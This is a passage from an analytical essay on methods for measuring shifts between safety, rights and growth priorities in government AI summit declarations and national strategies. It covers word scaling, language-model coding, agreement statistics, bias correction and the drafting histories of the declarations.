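Latent semantic scaling, which Watanabe published in 2021, is a compromise between a fixed dictionary and no dictionary. The researcher picks a few seed words for each end of the scale. The program learns from a large corpus which words occur in similar contexts and represents each word's meaning as a list of numbers, called an embedding. It then scores every other word by its similarity to the seeds. Suppose the safety seeds are "risk" and "harm" and the growth seeds are "growth" and "adoption". If "catastrophic" had similarities of 0.6 and 0.7 to the safety seeds and 0.1 and 0 to the growth seeds, its score would be (0.6 + 0.7 − 0.1 − 0) ÷ 4 = 0.3. A text's position is the average score of its words.

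The Bletchley sentence about "catastrophic" harm would then count as safety language. But the method is still a weighted word count, so it would give nearly the same score to "rules that reduce harm" and "rules that do harm", even though governments using these phrases would be on opposite sides of the argument.

Language models can read whole sentences, so they should do better with this kind of difference. In *Positioning Political Texts with Large Language Models by Asking and Averaging*, Le Mens and Gallego (2023) tested a simple method. They asked a model to score each sentence separately on a scale from 0 to 100, or to answer that the sentence was irrelevant to the question. The document's position is the average of the scores.

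They ran four tests, each against an independent benchmark:

| Texts | Scale | Benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| 899 tweets by members of the US Congress | Left to right | Average ratings from about 20 people per tweet |
| 100 tweets by each senator of the 117th Congress | Left to right | Senators' votes |
| 18 British party manifestos | Economic policy; social policy | Political scientists' sentence ratings |
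| 36 European Parliament speeches in 10 languages | Against or for a subsidy | Ratings by crowd workers, from six translations |

With the best models, the correlations were above 0.90. The models were generally more accurate than classifiers trained on large collections of examples, including one million tweets. For single tweets, a model's rating was about as good as the average rating from four or more people. Rating 900 tweets cost $1.50 with GPT-4 and £1,626 with human raters. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so current ones would probably do at least as well.

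The results on manifestos and speeches are encouraging for work on national strategies. The models rated the European speeches in their original languages, so a researcher would not have to drop every strategy that lacks an English version. Le Mens and Gallego also found that the models were less accurate when given a whole manifesto at once than when they rated it sentence by sentence.

Still, they advise against skipping validation in a new domain, and none of their tests covered AI policy. Joint declarations are probably harder to place on a scale than party manifestos. Labour and Conservative manifestos are far apart, which makes a high correlation easier to get, whereas declarations are likely to differ less because all parties have to accept the wording.

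A model's training data can also affect its ratings. Le Mens and Gallego chose tweets from after GPT-4's training cut-off, so that the model could not have seen them. This isn't possible when a 2026 model rates the Bletchley Declaration, because its training data very likely includes the declaration and many articles saying that Bletchley was about safety and that later summits weren't. If the model recognises the text, its rating may partly reflect those articles, whose claim the researcher wants to test. Removing names, dates and words such as "Chakras" would help, as would checking whether the model can still identify which summit a sentence comes from.

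An average can also hide whether a text treats safety and growth separately or together. A declaration in which half the sentences are purely about safety (rated, say, 10 out of 100) and half purely about growth (rated 90) averages 50, as does one in which every sentence is about safe adoption. This is arguably the most interesting difference between the summits, so a study should publish the spread of the ratings along with the average. The spread also makes averages for short texts imprecise. If sentence ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points, the average of 30 sentences has a standard error of about 4.6, and two declarations of that length would have to differ by about 13 points for the gap to be statistically meaningful. The models' rating errors add further uncertainty, though a sample of human ratings can be used to correct for them.

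Some researchers ask for comparisons instead of ratings. A model sees two passages and picks the one that puts more weight on safety, and a formula turns many such choices into positions:

P(a chosen over b) = e^θₐ ÷ (e^θₐ + e^θ_b)

If passage a is one unit further towards safety than passage b, the model should choose it about 73% of the time. Comparing is often easier than giving a number out of 100, but the number of pairs grows quickly. The five declarations have roughly 150 sentences, and 150 sentences make 11,175 pairs. Le Mens and Gallego contrast their own approach with an earlier version in which researchers asked models to compare politicians by name. The memory problem arises again there, because the answers depend entirely on what the model learned about the politicians in training.

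The methods so far do not separate emphasis from opinion. *Semantic Scaling* (Burnham, 2024) comes closest to doing so. It uses a language model to classify the stance each document takes, which produces something like survey answers. It then applies item response theory, which is used to score many standardised tests and accounts for some questions separating candidates better than others. For AI texts, "AI should be trustworthy" would not separate governments, because they all agree with it, but "A public authority should be able to stop the release of a model" would separate them well. The researcher defines the scale by choosing the statements, so it could run from looser to stricter control and leave out growth. Declarations may contain too few clear stances for this method, but national strategies and laws should contain more.

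### Fifty-six national strategies on one map

The most ambitious attempt to place governments' AI texts on a common scale is probably the x.Machina analysis of 2026. Antoine and Chalmers scored 56 strategies on eight themes: ethics, regulation, growth, innovation, public services, data, workforce and climate. They describe the scoring as based on the text and not on keywords, so two strategies can score similarly even if they use different words.

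They built two measures from the eight themes. Governance orientation compares the amount of language about ethics and regulation with the amount about growth and innovation, so it is close to the scale commentators have in mind when they describe a shift. Functional emphasis is how much a strategy stresses what AI should deliver, such as growth, innovation, public services and data infrastructure. They then grouped the countries by their profiles on all eight themes, which produced four clusters.

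| Cluster, as Antoine and Chalmers name it | Members they mention |
|---|---|
| Balanced (Ethics + Regulation), the largest | Canada, France, Germany, Malaysia, Mexico, New Zealand, Saudi Arabia, South Korea |
| Growth-oriented (Climate + Data) | Australia, Austria, Bangladesh, Belgium, Brazil, Britain, Colombia, Denmark, Ethiopia, Ireland, Italy, Moldova, Sweden, United States |
| Balanced (Economic + Public) | Argentina, China, Estonia, Greece, India, Japan, Lithuania, Peru, Singapore |
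| Low-salience (Ethics + Regulation) | Cyprus, Finland, Jamaica, Malawi, United Arab Emirates |

The clusters don't follow the American, European and Chinese camps into which writers on AI governance often sort countries. CERRE, a Brussels think tank, uses a similar division in *AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026), which maps the positions of the United States, China, the EU and a group of "middle powers". EU members are in all four clusters. The United States shares a cluster with Britain and Australia, but also with Ethiopia and Bangladesh, and China shares one with India and Japan. China is very close to Scotland, which has its own strategy in the dataset, on functional emphasis, although the two differ on governance orientation.

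An older study supports part of this. In *A cluster analysis of national AI strategies*, Denford, Dawson and Desouza (2023) rated 34 countries' strategies as high, medium or low on six aspects, including data management, AI governance and target industries. They also grouped China, India and Japan together, as countries mostly interested in the promise of AI. The grouping is more believable because two different methods produced it.

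The two analyses differ on the United States. Denford and colleagues described it as much more concerned with the perils of AI and rated it high on all six aspects, while the x.Machina analysis puts it in the growth-oriented cluster. Some of that difference is probably a real shift, since a new administration wrote the 2025 Action Plan that Antoine and Chalmers used. But the 2023 ratings recorded whether a strategy mentioned each item on a list, which favours long and thorough documents, while x.Machina's ratings record how much weight each theme gets. A document that mentions every danger but is mostly about growth could therefore rate high in the first analysis and fall in the growth-oriented cluster in the second.

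The legislative recommendations of March 2026, which would move the United States on the map, are a better example of the problem. Antoine and Chalmers don't treat the move as a change of policy, because the recommendations are thinner and more targeted than the Action Plan and serve a different purpose. A time series that plotted the two documents as consecutive points would show the country changing position within a year. The Seoul problem therefore affects even the most carefully built scale so far, and the map is a poor baseline for measuring change unless the next edition uses the same kind of document for each country.

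One weakness of the two measures is that both include growth and innovation. A government that adds a chapter on growth therefore moves along both axes at once, and this overlap produces some of the pattern on the map. The article also reports no comparison with human readers' ratings, which Le Mens and Gallego would ask for first.

### Where do rights go?

If a single scale from safety to growth were enough to describe these texts, two texts with similar scores should also treat rights similarly. The Bletchley declaration (+2.0) and the 2026 Paris declaration (+1.7) have similar scores, but the UK government's copy of the Bletchley declaration refers to human rights three times, while the 2026 declaration never uses the word "rights". This suggests that one scale is not enough, but it is not decisive. At the Bletchley rate, a text as long as the 2026 declaration would contain only two or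 three such references, and would contain none about one time in ten by chance.

The 2025 Paris statement is a clearer problem for the single line. At +0.5 it lies between the safety texts and New Delhi, so it looks like a compromise or a halfway stage. A second log-ratio can set rights words against the safety and growth words combined:

rights position = ln[(R + 0.5) ÷ (S + G + 0.5)]

Bletchley is at −2.4 on this scale, the 2025 Paris statement at −0.9 and the 2026 Paris declaration at −3.8, so the 2025 text is at one extreme rather than between the other two. The gap between the two Paris texts is 2.9 with a standard error of 1.5, which is about as strong as the evidence can be when the comparison is four words against none. On this reading, the 2025 summit was more a step sideways than a step from safety towards growth, and the "shift" that commentators describe combines two movements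 in different directions.

A single scale from safety to growth can hide differences in rights language. A text with 40% safety, 40% growth and 20% rights language has the same position, zero, as one with 10% safety, 10% growth and 80% rights language. Describing three shares that add up to 100% takes two numbers, unless one share can be predicted from another. Five declarations are too few to tell whether it can, but the English-language national strategies might be enough. A researcher could fit models with one and two dimensions to most of the words and test which better predicts the rest.

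x.Machina's governance orientation has a related gap. It puts ethics and regulation together at one end, and safety is not among the eight themes. A government that replaced its chapter on privacy and discrimination with one on losing control of AI might stay exactly where it was on the map. For anyone asking whether safety has come back since 2025, that would be the most important change to detect.

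Adding a second line for rights means choosing its opposite end, and there is no standard choice. Lowe and colleagues list human rights among the manifesto categories with no natural opposite in the coding scheme. The best-known left-right index built on that scheme counts human rights as a right-wing subject, beside military strength and free enterprise, a grouping that few people who work on AI would find intuitive. In AI policy the opposite of rights may be state security, for example in arguments over police use of facial recognition. If so, "security" can't simply go on the safety list, because some of the governments that use the word most would be moving away from rights when they used it.

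## How does coding texts by category work, and can language models do it?

In agenda coding, coders read each passage and assign it a category. Reading the word "security" in context, they can usually tell whether the writer means protecting a model from thieves or protecting a state from its critics. This takes far more work than counting words, so researchers increasingly use language models to do the reading, but the models' mistakes can look like changes in priorities.

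### One codebook for all of politics

The best-known codebook belongs to the Comparative Agendas Project, a network of political scientists who code government activity in over twenty countries, according to *Comparative Policy Agendas* (2019). Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones wrote the original version, and the Comparative Agendas Project's *CAP Codebook* now has 21 major topics and 220 subtopics. Coders give each item, such as a bill, a hearing or a front-page story, a single code. The measure is then a simple share:

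share of topic k in year t = 100 × items coded k in year t ÷ all items in year t

If a parliament holds 200 hearings and 6 are about defence, defence has 3% of that agenda. The shares add up to 100%, so one topic's share can only grow if another's shrinks. This makes a topic's share come closer to the idea of a priority than a word count does.

The codes have to mean the same thing in every country and decade. The Comparative Agendas Project's *Master Topics Codebook* (2022) warns of "coding drift", which happens when national teams struggle to fit their own policies into the common categories. The American team recodes old material when it changes a subtopic. According to the project's *US Codebook Revisions and Dataset Updates*, the team abolished subtopic 336 in the 2019 revision and recoded every item in it. Anyone coding AI texts should do the same. If a researcher added a code for misalignment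 in 2026 without recoding the 2023 texts, the chart would show concern about misalignment starting in 2026, even if the 2023 texts had expressed it.

### How agenda researchers recognise a sudden change

With a long series of shares, researchers can check whether a change is unusually large. They calculate the yearly changes in every topic's share, pool them and look at the distribution. If governments adjusted their attention a little at a time, in response to many unrelated pieces of news, the changes would roughly follow a bell curve. In practice, most topics' shares barely change in most years, and a few jump. Baumgartner and Jones called this pattern punctuated equilibrium.

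One measure of the pattern is kurtosis, which is large when a few extreme changes account for most of the variation:

kurtosis = average of (change − mean)⁴ ÷ [average of (change − mean)²]²

A bell curve has a kurtosis of 3. Suppose that, of 20 yearly changes, nine are up by one percentage point, nine down by one point, one up by ten and one down by ten. Their kurtosis is about 8.4, even though 18 of the 20 changes are small.

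Five summit declarations give only four changes, too few for this test. Political attention normally moves in jumps, so the near-disappearance of "risk" between Bletchley and the 2025 Paris summit is not suspicious just because it was abrupt. But a new drafter could also cause an abrupt change in wording.

A shift in attention can also look larger or smaller depending on whether researchers report it as a percentage change or in percentage points. A topic that grows from 0.5% to 1.5% of the agenda has risen by 200%, while one that grows from 20% to 21% has risen by only 5%, although both gained one percentage point. AI was a tiny topic in most parliaments until recently, so percentage changes will make its rise look very large.

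### Where AI falls in the codebook

The codebook doesn't name AI. The nearest subtopic is 1709, Computers, which covers the computer industry, regulation of the internet and computer security. Other parts of AI policy belong elsewhere:

| Subject of the passage | Nearest subtopic | Major topic |
|---|---|---|
| Rules for AI developers | 1709 Computers | Technology |
| Joint research between countries | 1705 Science Transfer | Technology |
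| Privacy | 208 Right to Privacy | Civil Rights |
| Human rights worldwide | 1925 Human Rights | International Affairs |
| Keeping up with foreign rivals | 1806 Competitiveness | Foreign Trade |
| Retraining workers | 502 Employment Training | Labor |

If coders treat a whole declaration as one item, they will probably give every summit text the same technology code, and the measured shift between Bletchley and New Delhi will be zero. Coding by paragraph works better for rights, which mostly have their own codes. But it splits paragraphs on growth among the technology, trade and labour codes, and it doesn't separate safety from support for the computer industry. A paragraph on testing models for dangerous behaviour and one on subsidising chip companies could both be coded under subtopic 1709.

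Adding a subtopic for AI would help measure salience, for example whether parliaments spend more time on AI than on space. It would not separate the priorities of safety, rights and growth, because the codebook, like a topic model, sorts items by subject.

### A codebook that could separate the frames

A codebook for frames has to ask which problem a passage presents. Here is a sketch:

| Code | Problem that the passage presents | Typical remedies |
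|---|---|---|
| Safety | Severe harm from powerful systems, through misuse or loss of control | Testing, incident reports, shutdown |
| Security | Attackers who steal AI systems or tamper with them | Protection of models and data |
| Rights | Damage to freedoms, privacy or equal treatment | Law, transparency, human oversight |
| Growth | Missing out on AI's benefits | Investment, skills, wide use, fewer rules |
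| Inclusion and sustainability | Some countries or groups falling behind; energy use | Shared infrastructure, efficient systems |
| None | Thanks to the host, references to earlier meetings | |

Coders assign each sentence to a category by its meaning, whatever words it uses. Three fragments from the summit texts show how this works.

In the 2026 Paris declaration, developers promise "fail-safe mechanisms to shut down model operations". A count of the words "safe" and "risk" misses this, but any coder would put it in the safety category.

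The New Delhi text includes the statement "AI holds the potential to uplift all sections of society". It contains no growth word from the earlier lists, but most coders would still choose growth. Some might choose inclusion because of "all sections", so the codebook needs a rule, for example that a sentence counts as inclusion only if it presents somebody as left out.

The hard sentence to code is from Seoul: "safety is a key element in furtherance of responsible AI innovation". Coders who go by the subject of the sentence would label it safety, while those who go by the goal would label it growth, since safety appears there as a means to innovation. Both rules are defensible, but they would show different trends across the summits. Under the goal rule, "safe adoption" in the 2026 Paris declaration counts as growth, so the return to safety looks smaller. Coders could also record a main and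 a secondary code for each sentence. The shares of the main codes would still add up to 100%, and researchers could separately count how often governments join two frames, which may be more interesting. Whichever rule they choose, they should fix it before coding and apply it to every year.

### How much coders agree

Two people with the same codebook will not always choose the same code. The usual measure of their agreement is Krippendorff's alpha:

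α = 1 − observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the coders did no better than chance. Suppose two coders sort ten sentences into growth and safety. Both choose growth for six and safety for two, and they disagree on the other two. The observed disagreement is 2 ÷ 10 = 0.2. Together they assign 20 labels, 14 for growth and 6 for safety. Of the 190 ways to pair up 20 labels, 14 × 6 = 84 combine growth with safety, so the disagreement expected by chance is 84 ÷ 190 = 0.44. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.2 ÷ 0.44, or 0.55, although the coders agreed on 80% of the sentences. Klaus Krippendorff, who devised the measure, advised relying on data with an alpha of at least 0.80 and drawing only tentative conclusions between 0.67 and 0.80.

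Now suppose the same coders agree on growth for eight sentences and disagree on the other two, as before. They still agree 80% of the time, but alpha falls to −0.06 because only two of the 20 labels are now for safety, and they never gave that label to the same sentence. This could easily happen with a text like the New Delhi declaration, where safety sentences are rare. A study of change therefore needs a separate agreement test for each period, with enough examples of the rarest frame.

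Coders also tend to agree less on a text's position than on its subject. *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) lists alphas for an existing set of hand-coded sentences from British party manifestos: 0.86 for a sentence's issue, 0.71 for whether it was left or right on the economy, and 0.75 for its position on social questions. A frame lies somewhere between a subject and a position, so an alpha of 0.75 would be a respectable result for the codebook above.

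### Two studies that code AI policy by reading

*Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (Iluobe and Selvan, 2026) comes closest to agenda coding of AI priorities in Africa, a region that most databases neglect. Iluobe and Selvan read 35 speeches, press releases and statements issued from 2023 to 2026 by ten governments and the African Union, along with the national strategies of thirteen countries and the African Union's own strategy.

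They rated each strategy on four dimensions. Tone could be enthusiastic, instrumental (AI as a development tool that needs managing) or cautious. Development emphasis measured how far the document presented AI as a driver of economic transformation, and safety measured how prominent risks and governance were. Framework depth recorded whether the document had concrete mechanisms for implementation and monitoring. For the speeches, they sorted governments into Development Champions, Governance Advocates and Strategic Balancers, who combine the first two postures.

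Emphasis on development was high in all 14 strategies. Emphasis on safety was high in two (Nigeria and Morocco), medium or medium-high in six and low in the other six. Among the speeches, the four governments rated low on safety (Ethiopia, Zambia, Côte d'Ivoire and Uganda) were the four Development Champions.

Iluobe and Selvan considered topic modelling and trained classifiers but rejected them. African governments have made few statements that are mainly about AI, and these vary too much in genre, length and language for a program to learn stable categories. That was sensible, because 49 documents are few enough to read. Two people could also have coded all 49 independently without much work, but the essay reports no agreement figure. One would have helped with Ethiopia, whose strategy is rated medium-high on safety even though the essay's discussion groups the country with those that focus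 much more heavily on adoption. The low rating of Ethiopia's speeches may explain this, or a second coder might have rated the strategy differently.

Their definition of safety is also broader than the safety frame at Bletchley. They divide it into proximate safety, which includes disinformation, surveillance, biased algorithms and cybercrime, and structural safety, which includes concentrated power, weakened human oversight and AI systems with misaligned goals. Nearly all the safety language they found was proximate, and much of that would count as rights under the codebook above. A high rating for Morocco therefore doesn't mean Morocco wrote about the same dangers as the Bletchley signatories. The ratings also don't show change over time, because each government gets one rating for the whole period.

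Sumit, Buragohain and Singh (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Governance as Policy Discourse*, combined reading with computation to study Indian documents. They narrowed 260 documents to seven, divided those into 37 sections, and interpreted the sections through four orientations. The productivist orientation has indicators such as innovation and competitiveness, another covers skills and employability, a third covers inclusion and public trust, and the protective orientation groups rights, privacy and risk mitigation. They found that opportunity dominated and that risk appeared mainly in sections on regulation.

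That result fits the absence of "risk" from the New Delhi declaration, but the selection of documents probably contributed to the result. Sumit and colleagues chose documents to represent different sides of Indian policy, and three of the seven are 2025 reports from one government body on economic growth, jobs and inclusion. Their scheme also combines rights and risk in the protective orientation, so it couldn't show one replacing the other.

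### Classifiers trained on hand-coded texts

Researchers can automate the coding by training a model on many thousands of passages that people have already coded, or by giving a general language model the codebook in a prompt and asking it to apply the categories.

The Comparative Agendas Project has decades of hand-coded material, so it suits the first approach. Sebők, Máté and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging Open Large Language Models for Multilingual Policy Topic Classification*, describe the Babel Machine, a free system that sorts texts into the project's 21 major topics. They measured its accuracy with the F1 score, which combines precision and recall into one number:

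F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The system covers nine languages, and its F1 exceeded 0.75 in 24 of 41 tested combinations of language and type of text, such as media or parliamentary speech. *Supercharging Agenda Setting Research* (2026) extends automatic coding to speeches from 28 European parliaments, using the same topics.

Subtopics are harder to classify. The model card for poltextlab's *xlm-roberta-large-pooled-cap-minor-v5*, a classifier for the project's subtopics, lists an average F1 of 0.81 when common subtopics count for more and 0.63 when all subtopics count equally. So the model does well on common subtopics and much worse on rare ones, and AI was a rare subject in most of the material such models learned from. These classifiers could show whether European parliaments now spend more time on technology. Classifying frames would first require a large hand-coded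 training set.

### Language models that follow a codebook

A general language model needs no training set. In *How Governments Frame Artificial Intelligence*, Zhumadilov uses language models to analyze the national AI strategies of 86 countries from 2017 to 2026, in their various languages. He can therefore include strategies that have no English version, which Faveri and Bhasin had to leave out. He follows the political scientist Robert Entman, who divided a frame into four parts: a definition of the problem, a cause, a moral judgement and a recommended treatment. The model extracts these parts from the texts, and the combinations that emerge become the frames. Each strategy then gets salience scores, which measure the share of its emphasis that goes to each frame.

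His preliminary result is that strategies usually combine several frames, with no single one dominant. They most commonly emphasize building capacity, while frames about sovereignty and dependence on foreign technology are concentrated among lower-income states and middle powers. Zhumadilov describes extensive checks against human judgement, but his abstract gives no agreement figures. He also aims to explain differences between countries by income, region, regime type and AI capacity. The corpus covers the years in which priorities supposedly shifted, so the same scores could show change within countries that published more than one strategy.

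The MIT AI Risk Initiative has applied the same approach on a larger scale to the laws and policy documents in AGORA. *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (Mylius, Slattery and colleagues, 2025) reported the pilot. According to CSET, the team compared five language models with six human reviewers on six documents, then chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 to code over 950 documents. The model scores each document from 1 to 3 on each of 24 risks. A score of 1 means the document doesn't mention the risk, 2 means it covers the risk in a few sentences without specific measures, and 3 means it sets out clear measures, usually in at least a paragraph.

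Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, used these scores for 684 federal documents, both proposed and enacted, from January 2020 to 20 January 2026. Here are some of the results:

| Risk | Documents that mention it | Documents with a score of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks on AI systems and security weaknesses | 332 | 73 |
| Governance failure | 267 | 107 |
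| Lack of capability or robustness | 261 | 71 |
| Loss of privacy | 184 | 48 |
| Dangerous capabilities | 123 | 40 |
| Unfair discrimination | 87 | 37 |
| AI pursuing its own goals against human ones | 38 | 10 |
| AI welfare and rights | 0 | 0 |

"Governance failure", meaning that rules or oversight fail to keep up with AI, has the most documents with a score of 3, but it is the least trustworthy row. Under the scoring instructions, a document describing ordinary governance structures doesn't count unless it explains how they might fail. But the MIT AI Risk Initiative says in its notes on the results that the model over-attributes coverage when a document contains governance language, which most documents in an archive of laws will. It also says on its website that the model's understanding of the category is "not correct enough" to support the finding that it is among the most covered risks.

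Six documents are a small test for 24 categories. Only 38 of the 684 federal texts mention AI pursuing its own goals, the category closest to the loss of control discussed at the summits. If the team had drawn the six documents at random from those texts, there would be a 71% chance that none mentioned it, which would have left agreement on that category almost untested. The MIT team has been checking more samples, and a systematic validation was still under way in its 2026 version, which uses documents up to 23 March.

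Small errors in a codebook may also matter more when a machine applies it. In the appendix of Hung and colleagues' paper, the definitions of fraud and weapons development are swapped, probably because of a layout mistake. A human coder would notice this at once, but a model given the same swap in its prompt might follow the definitions and exchange the counts for the two risks.

The list has no category for growth, so the scores can show that federal documents covered risk less, but not what they covered instead.

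Researchers also have to decide how strict the threshold should be. *The AI Risk Observatory* (2026) used a language model to code companies' annual reports and graded each mention of AI risk from 1 to 3 by how explicit it was. In 2025, 41.2% of reports had some risk label and 30.3% had an explicit one. Using the looser threshold one year and the stricter one the next would therefore produce an apparent fall of about 11 percentage points, even if the reports had not changed.

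Graded scores also favour narrow documents. *Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern*, an online analysis that scores AI governance texts on each risk, gives Anthropic's policy on scaling up its models 2.3 for alignment and control and the EU AI Act 1.3. But Anthropic's policy is mainly about alignment and control, and it scores only 0.3 on economic and systemic risks.

Language models can match human coders on simple questions. *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how the world's largest companies respond to AI risks, asked a model and several people whether each passage acknowledged any risk at all. Agreement between the model and the people, measured by Cohen's kappa, which is similar to alpha, ranged from 0.64 to 0.88, while agreement among the people ranged from 0.43 to 0.72. The model agreed with each person more than the people agreed with one another, perhaps because the people made more careless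 mistakes. The model also had to quote its evidence for each specific risk, and a human reviewer then used the quotes and the original documents to make the final decision about each company. This human review would be worth including in a study of strategies.

### How a good classifier can create a false trend

Suppose a researcher has 10,000 sentences from 2023 strategies and 10,000 from 2026 strategies, and exactly 30% of each set is about safety. The language model learned to recognize safety sentences from older texts, so it misses more of them in the 2026 strategies, which use newer vocabulary.

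| | 2023 texts | 2026 texts |
|---|---|---|
| Safety sentences | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Safety sentences the model finds | 2,700 (90%) | 1,800 (60%) |
| Other sentences it wrongly labels safety | 350 (5%) | 350 (5%) |
| Safety share according to the model | 30.5% | 21.5% |

The model codes 89% of the sentences correctly, which many researchers would consider good enough. Yet its labels show a fall of nine points that never happened. The usual standard error for the difference would be 0.6 points, so the false result would look highly significant, and collecting more texts would make it look even more certain.

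The researcher can correct this with a random sample of hand-coded sentences from each period. Naoki Egami and colleagues developed a general method for doing so, design-based supervised learning. Each sentence in the sample gets a corrected label:

corrected label = model's label + (human label − model's label) ÷ π

Labels are 1 for safety and 0 for anything else, and π is the probability that a sentence entered the sample. Sentences outside the sample keep the model's label. If coders read 200 of the 10,000 sentences, π is 0.02. A sampled safety sentence that the model missed gets the value 0 + 1 ÷ 0.02 = 50, because it represents about 50 missed sentences in the whole collection. A sampled sentence that the model wrongly labeled as safety gets 1 − 1 ÷ 0.02 = −49.

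If the sample mirrors the full set, the 200 sentences from 2026 contain 24 misses and 7 false alarms. The corrected total is 2,150 + 24 × 50 − 7 × 50 = 3,000, or 30%. The 2023 sample has 6 misses and 7 false alarms, so its corrected total is 3,050 + 6 × 50 − 7 × 50 = 3,000, which means there was no fall between the two years.

A real sample wouldn't match so neatly, and the correction adds the sampling error of the hand-coded sentences. In this example, the corrected difference between the years has a standard error of about 3.3 points, so only a shift of more than about 6.5 points could be distinguished from chance. The 400 hand-coded sentences alone would give a standard error of 4.6 points, so the model's 20,000 labels help, but much less than 20,000 hand-coded labels would.

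The method requires a sample that is random within each period, so a researcher who checks the model only on 2023 texts, or only on passages that are easy to classify, can't use it. It also requires correct human labels. If the coders' idea of safety changes between the two batches, the correction will carry that change into the result. Mixing the years together and hiding the dates is an easy precaution.

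### Conclusions that change with the model or the prompt

Researchers also have to choose a model and write a prompt, and these choices can change their conclusions. Baumann and colleagues call this "LLM hacking", after p-hacking, which means trying different analyses until one gives a significant result. They had 18 language models do 37 coding tasks from published datasets, with several prompts each, which produced 13 million labels. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses about differences between groups of texts, such as Conservative and Labour manifestos, and compared each conclusion with the one from the human labels.

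The best models led to a wrong conclusion for about 31% of the hypotheses, and the smallest for about half. The error rate ranged from 5% for detecting humour to over 65% for classifying ideology and frames with some models. A study of safety and growth would need to classify frames. The most common mistake was to miss a real difference.

Careful wording did not help much, since prompt design accounted for less than 1% of the variation in errors that Baumann and colleagues could explain. But by trying the available models with a few paraphrased prompts and picking the answer they wanted, they could produce a significant effect for 94% of the hypotheses where there was none, and reverse the direction of 68% of the true effects. Although no style of prompt was reliably better than the others, changing the model or prompt often changed whether an individual result was significant, especially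 if it was close to the threshold.

The models they tested, including GPT-4o and Llama 3, are well behind those of late 2026, which would surely make fewer coding errors. Better models reduce the risk but don't remove it, because the models' accuracy explained only 8% of the variation in risk. Agreement between human coders didn't predict the risk at all.

In their test of remedies, design-based supervised learning, the correction described above, brought false positives down to the expected level but increased the share of real effects that went undetected by up to 60 percentage points. With 100 hand-coded texts and no model, the false positive rate was around 10%, compared with 30–40% for studies that mixed human and model labels without correcting them. A small hand-coded sample is the safest evidence for checking whether commentators have imagined a shift, but a researcher who wants to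 avoid missing a modest shift needs many more hand-coded sentences.

Researchers have little reason to use a model for the summit declarations, because two people could code all 150 or so sentences in a day or two and publish every decision. National strategies are long enough to justify using a model, provided the researcher fixes the codebook, model and prompt in advance, also reports results from several other models, and hand-codes a random sample from each year. None of the coding studies described here has yet done this for safety, rights and growth over the period since Bletchley.

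## When does a change in wording not mean a change in priorities?

Canada, France, Japan, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom endorsed the Bletchley Declaration in 2023, the New Delhi declaration in February 2026 and the 2026 Paris declaration nine months later. The official lists published by the UK government, India's Ministry of External Affairs and the Government of the Netherlands include all five. On the log-ratio scale from safety to growth, the three texts score +2.0, −2.7 and +1.7. Either the five governments' priorities moved from safety to growth and most of the way back within three years, or a joint declaration is a poor measure of its signatories' priorities.

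Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026) counted 15, 14, 6 and 0 references to safety in the declarations of the four summits, which is close to the hand counts given earlier. Their counts appear in *For People, Planet, and Progress*, a set of essays from the think tank Carnegie India.

Both changes in wording could reflect real changes in priorities. Four of the five countries changed leaders between Bletchley and New Delhi, and new leaders often bring new priorities. The Paris signatories also had recent events to react to, and they cite a G7 meeting on AI in Evian and a UN Security Council meeting of 23 September, both held after the New Delhi summit. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) treats the first change as a shift in the global agenda.

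France is the hardest case for reading a change in wording as a change in priorities, because Emmanuel Macron was president throughout. Kapoor (2026) reported in *India AI summit* that he called for safety in New Delhi on 19 February, yet France endorsed a declaration there that never uses the word. Britain and Japan are difficult cases too. Combs (2026) reported in *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* that both signed a US-led declaration on protecting sensitive technology about a week after the Paris meeting. Their priorities almost certainly did not move from AI safety to guarding trade secrets in a week. Governments have many priorities at once, and they sign a text about one of them when it is offered.

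The second reading therefore fits the five better. Brookings could still be right about the agenda, since hosts can choose different subjects for discussion without any government changing how it ranks its aims.

### Who held the pen

A host effect is a change in a summit text that comes from who drafted and chaired it. France offers a partial test because it co-chaired the 2025 summit with India and hosted the November 2026 meeting alone. Mentions of "risk" rose from 1 in the first Paris text to 13 in the second, which suggests that the host's nationality did not determine the wording.

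The wording of a summit text may depend more on the people in charge than on the country. Anne Bouverot, the French official who ran the 2025 summit, had dismissed catastrophic risks as "science fiction", according to *Leaked*, an article on the AI policy news site Transformer. The meeting's purpose also matters. The Élysée titled its 2026 text "Paris Call for AI safety and security", and guests at a meeting on that subject were always going to write about risk.

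Comparing drafts is the best way to separate the host's wording from everyone else's, but first drafts are hard to get. The host usually writes the first draft, so later changes come from other delegations or are at least concessions to them.

Transformer published the earliest available text of the 2025 Paris statement, which is dated 30 January, eleven days before the summit opened. It contains six safety words and one use of "risk", the same as the final statement. The other governments therefore changed nothing on this subject in those eleven days, although they may have done so earlier.

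The leak also makes it harder to interpret the one substantive edit described earlier, which replaced a sentence about "mapping" AI governance with a weaker one. The mapping sentence is in the copy that the Council of the EU circulated on 7 February, but the leaked draft, which is a week older, already has the weaker sentence. The Council's secretariat probably reissued an older text, since its cover note mentions only "a minor update in the title", though somebody may have added the mapping sentence and removed it again within days. A researcher who sorted the drafts by cover date could therefore infer edits that nobody made.

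The New Delhi summit has a longer paper trail, starting with a release from the Indian government's Press Information Bureau (2025). The Austrian Parliament (2026) lists an EU paper that shows when talks with the European Commission were about to begin. The Council of the EU's *Declaration to be endorsed by the Commission on behalf of the Union* (2026) contains the last version of the text before the summit.

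| Date | Document | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Indian press release | A "Safe & Trusted AI" working group and a planned "AI Safety Commons" |
| 15 January 2026 | EU Council paper | The Commission's intention to enter talks on a declaration |
| 10 February | Revised draft | "Secure and Trusted AI" and a "Trusted AI Commons" |
| 13 February | Version for EU endorsement | The same wording |
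| 21 February | Published declaration | The same, with small language corrections |

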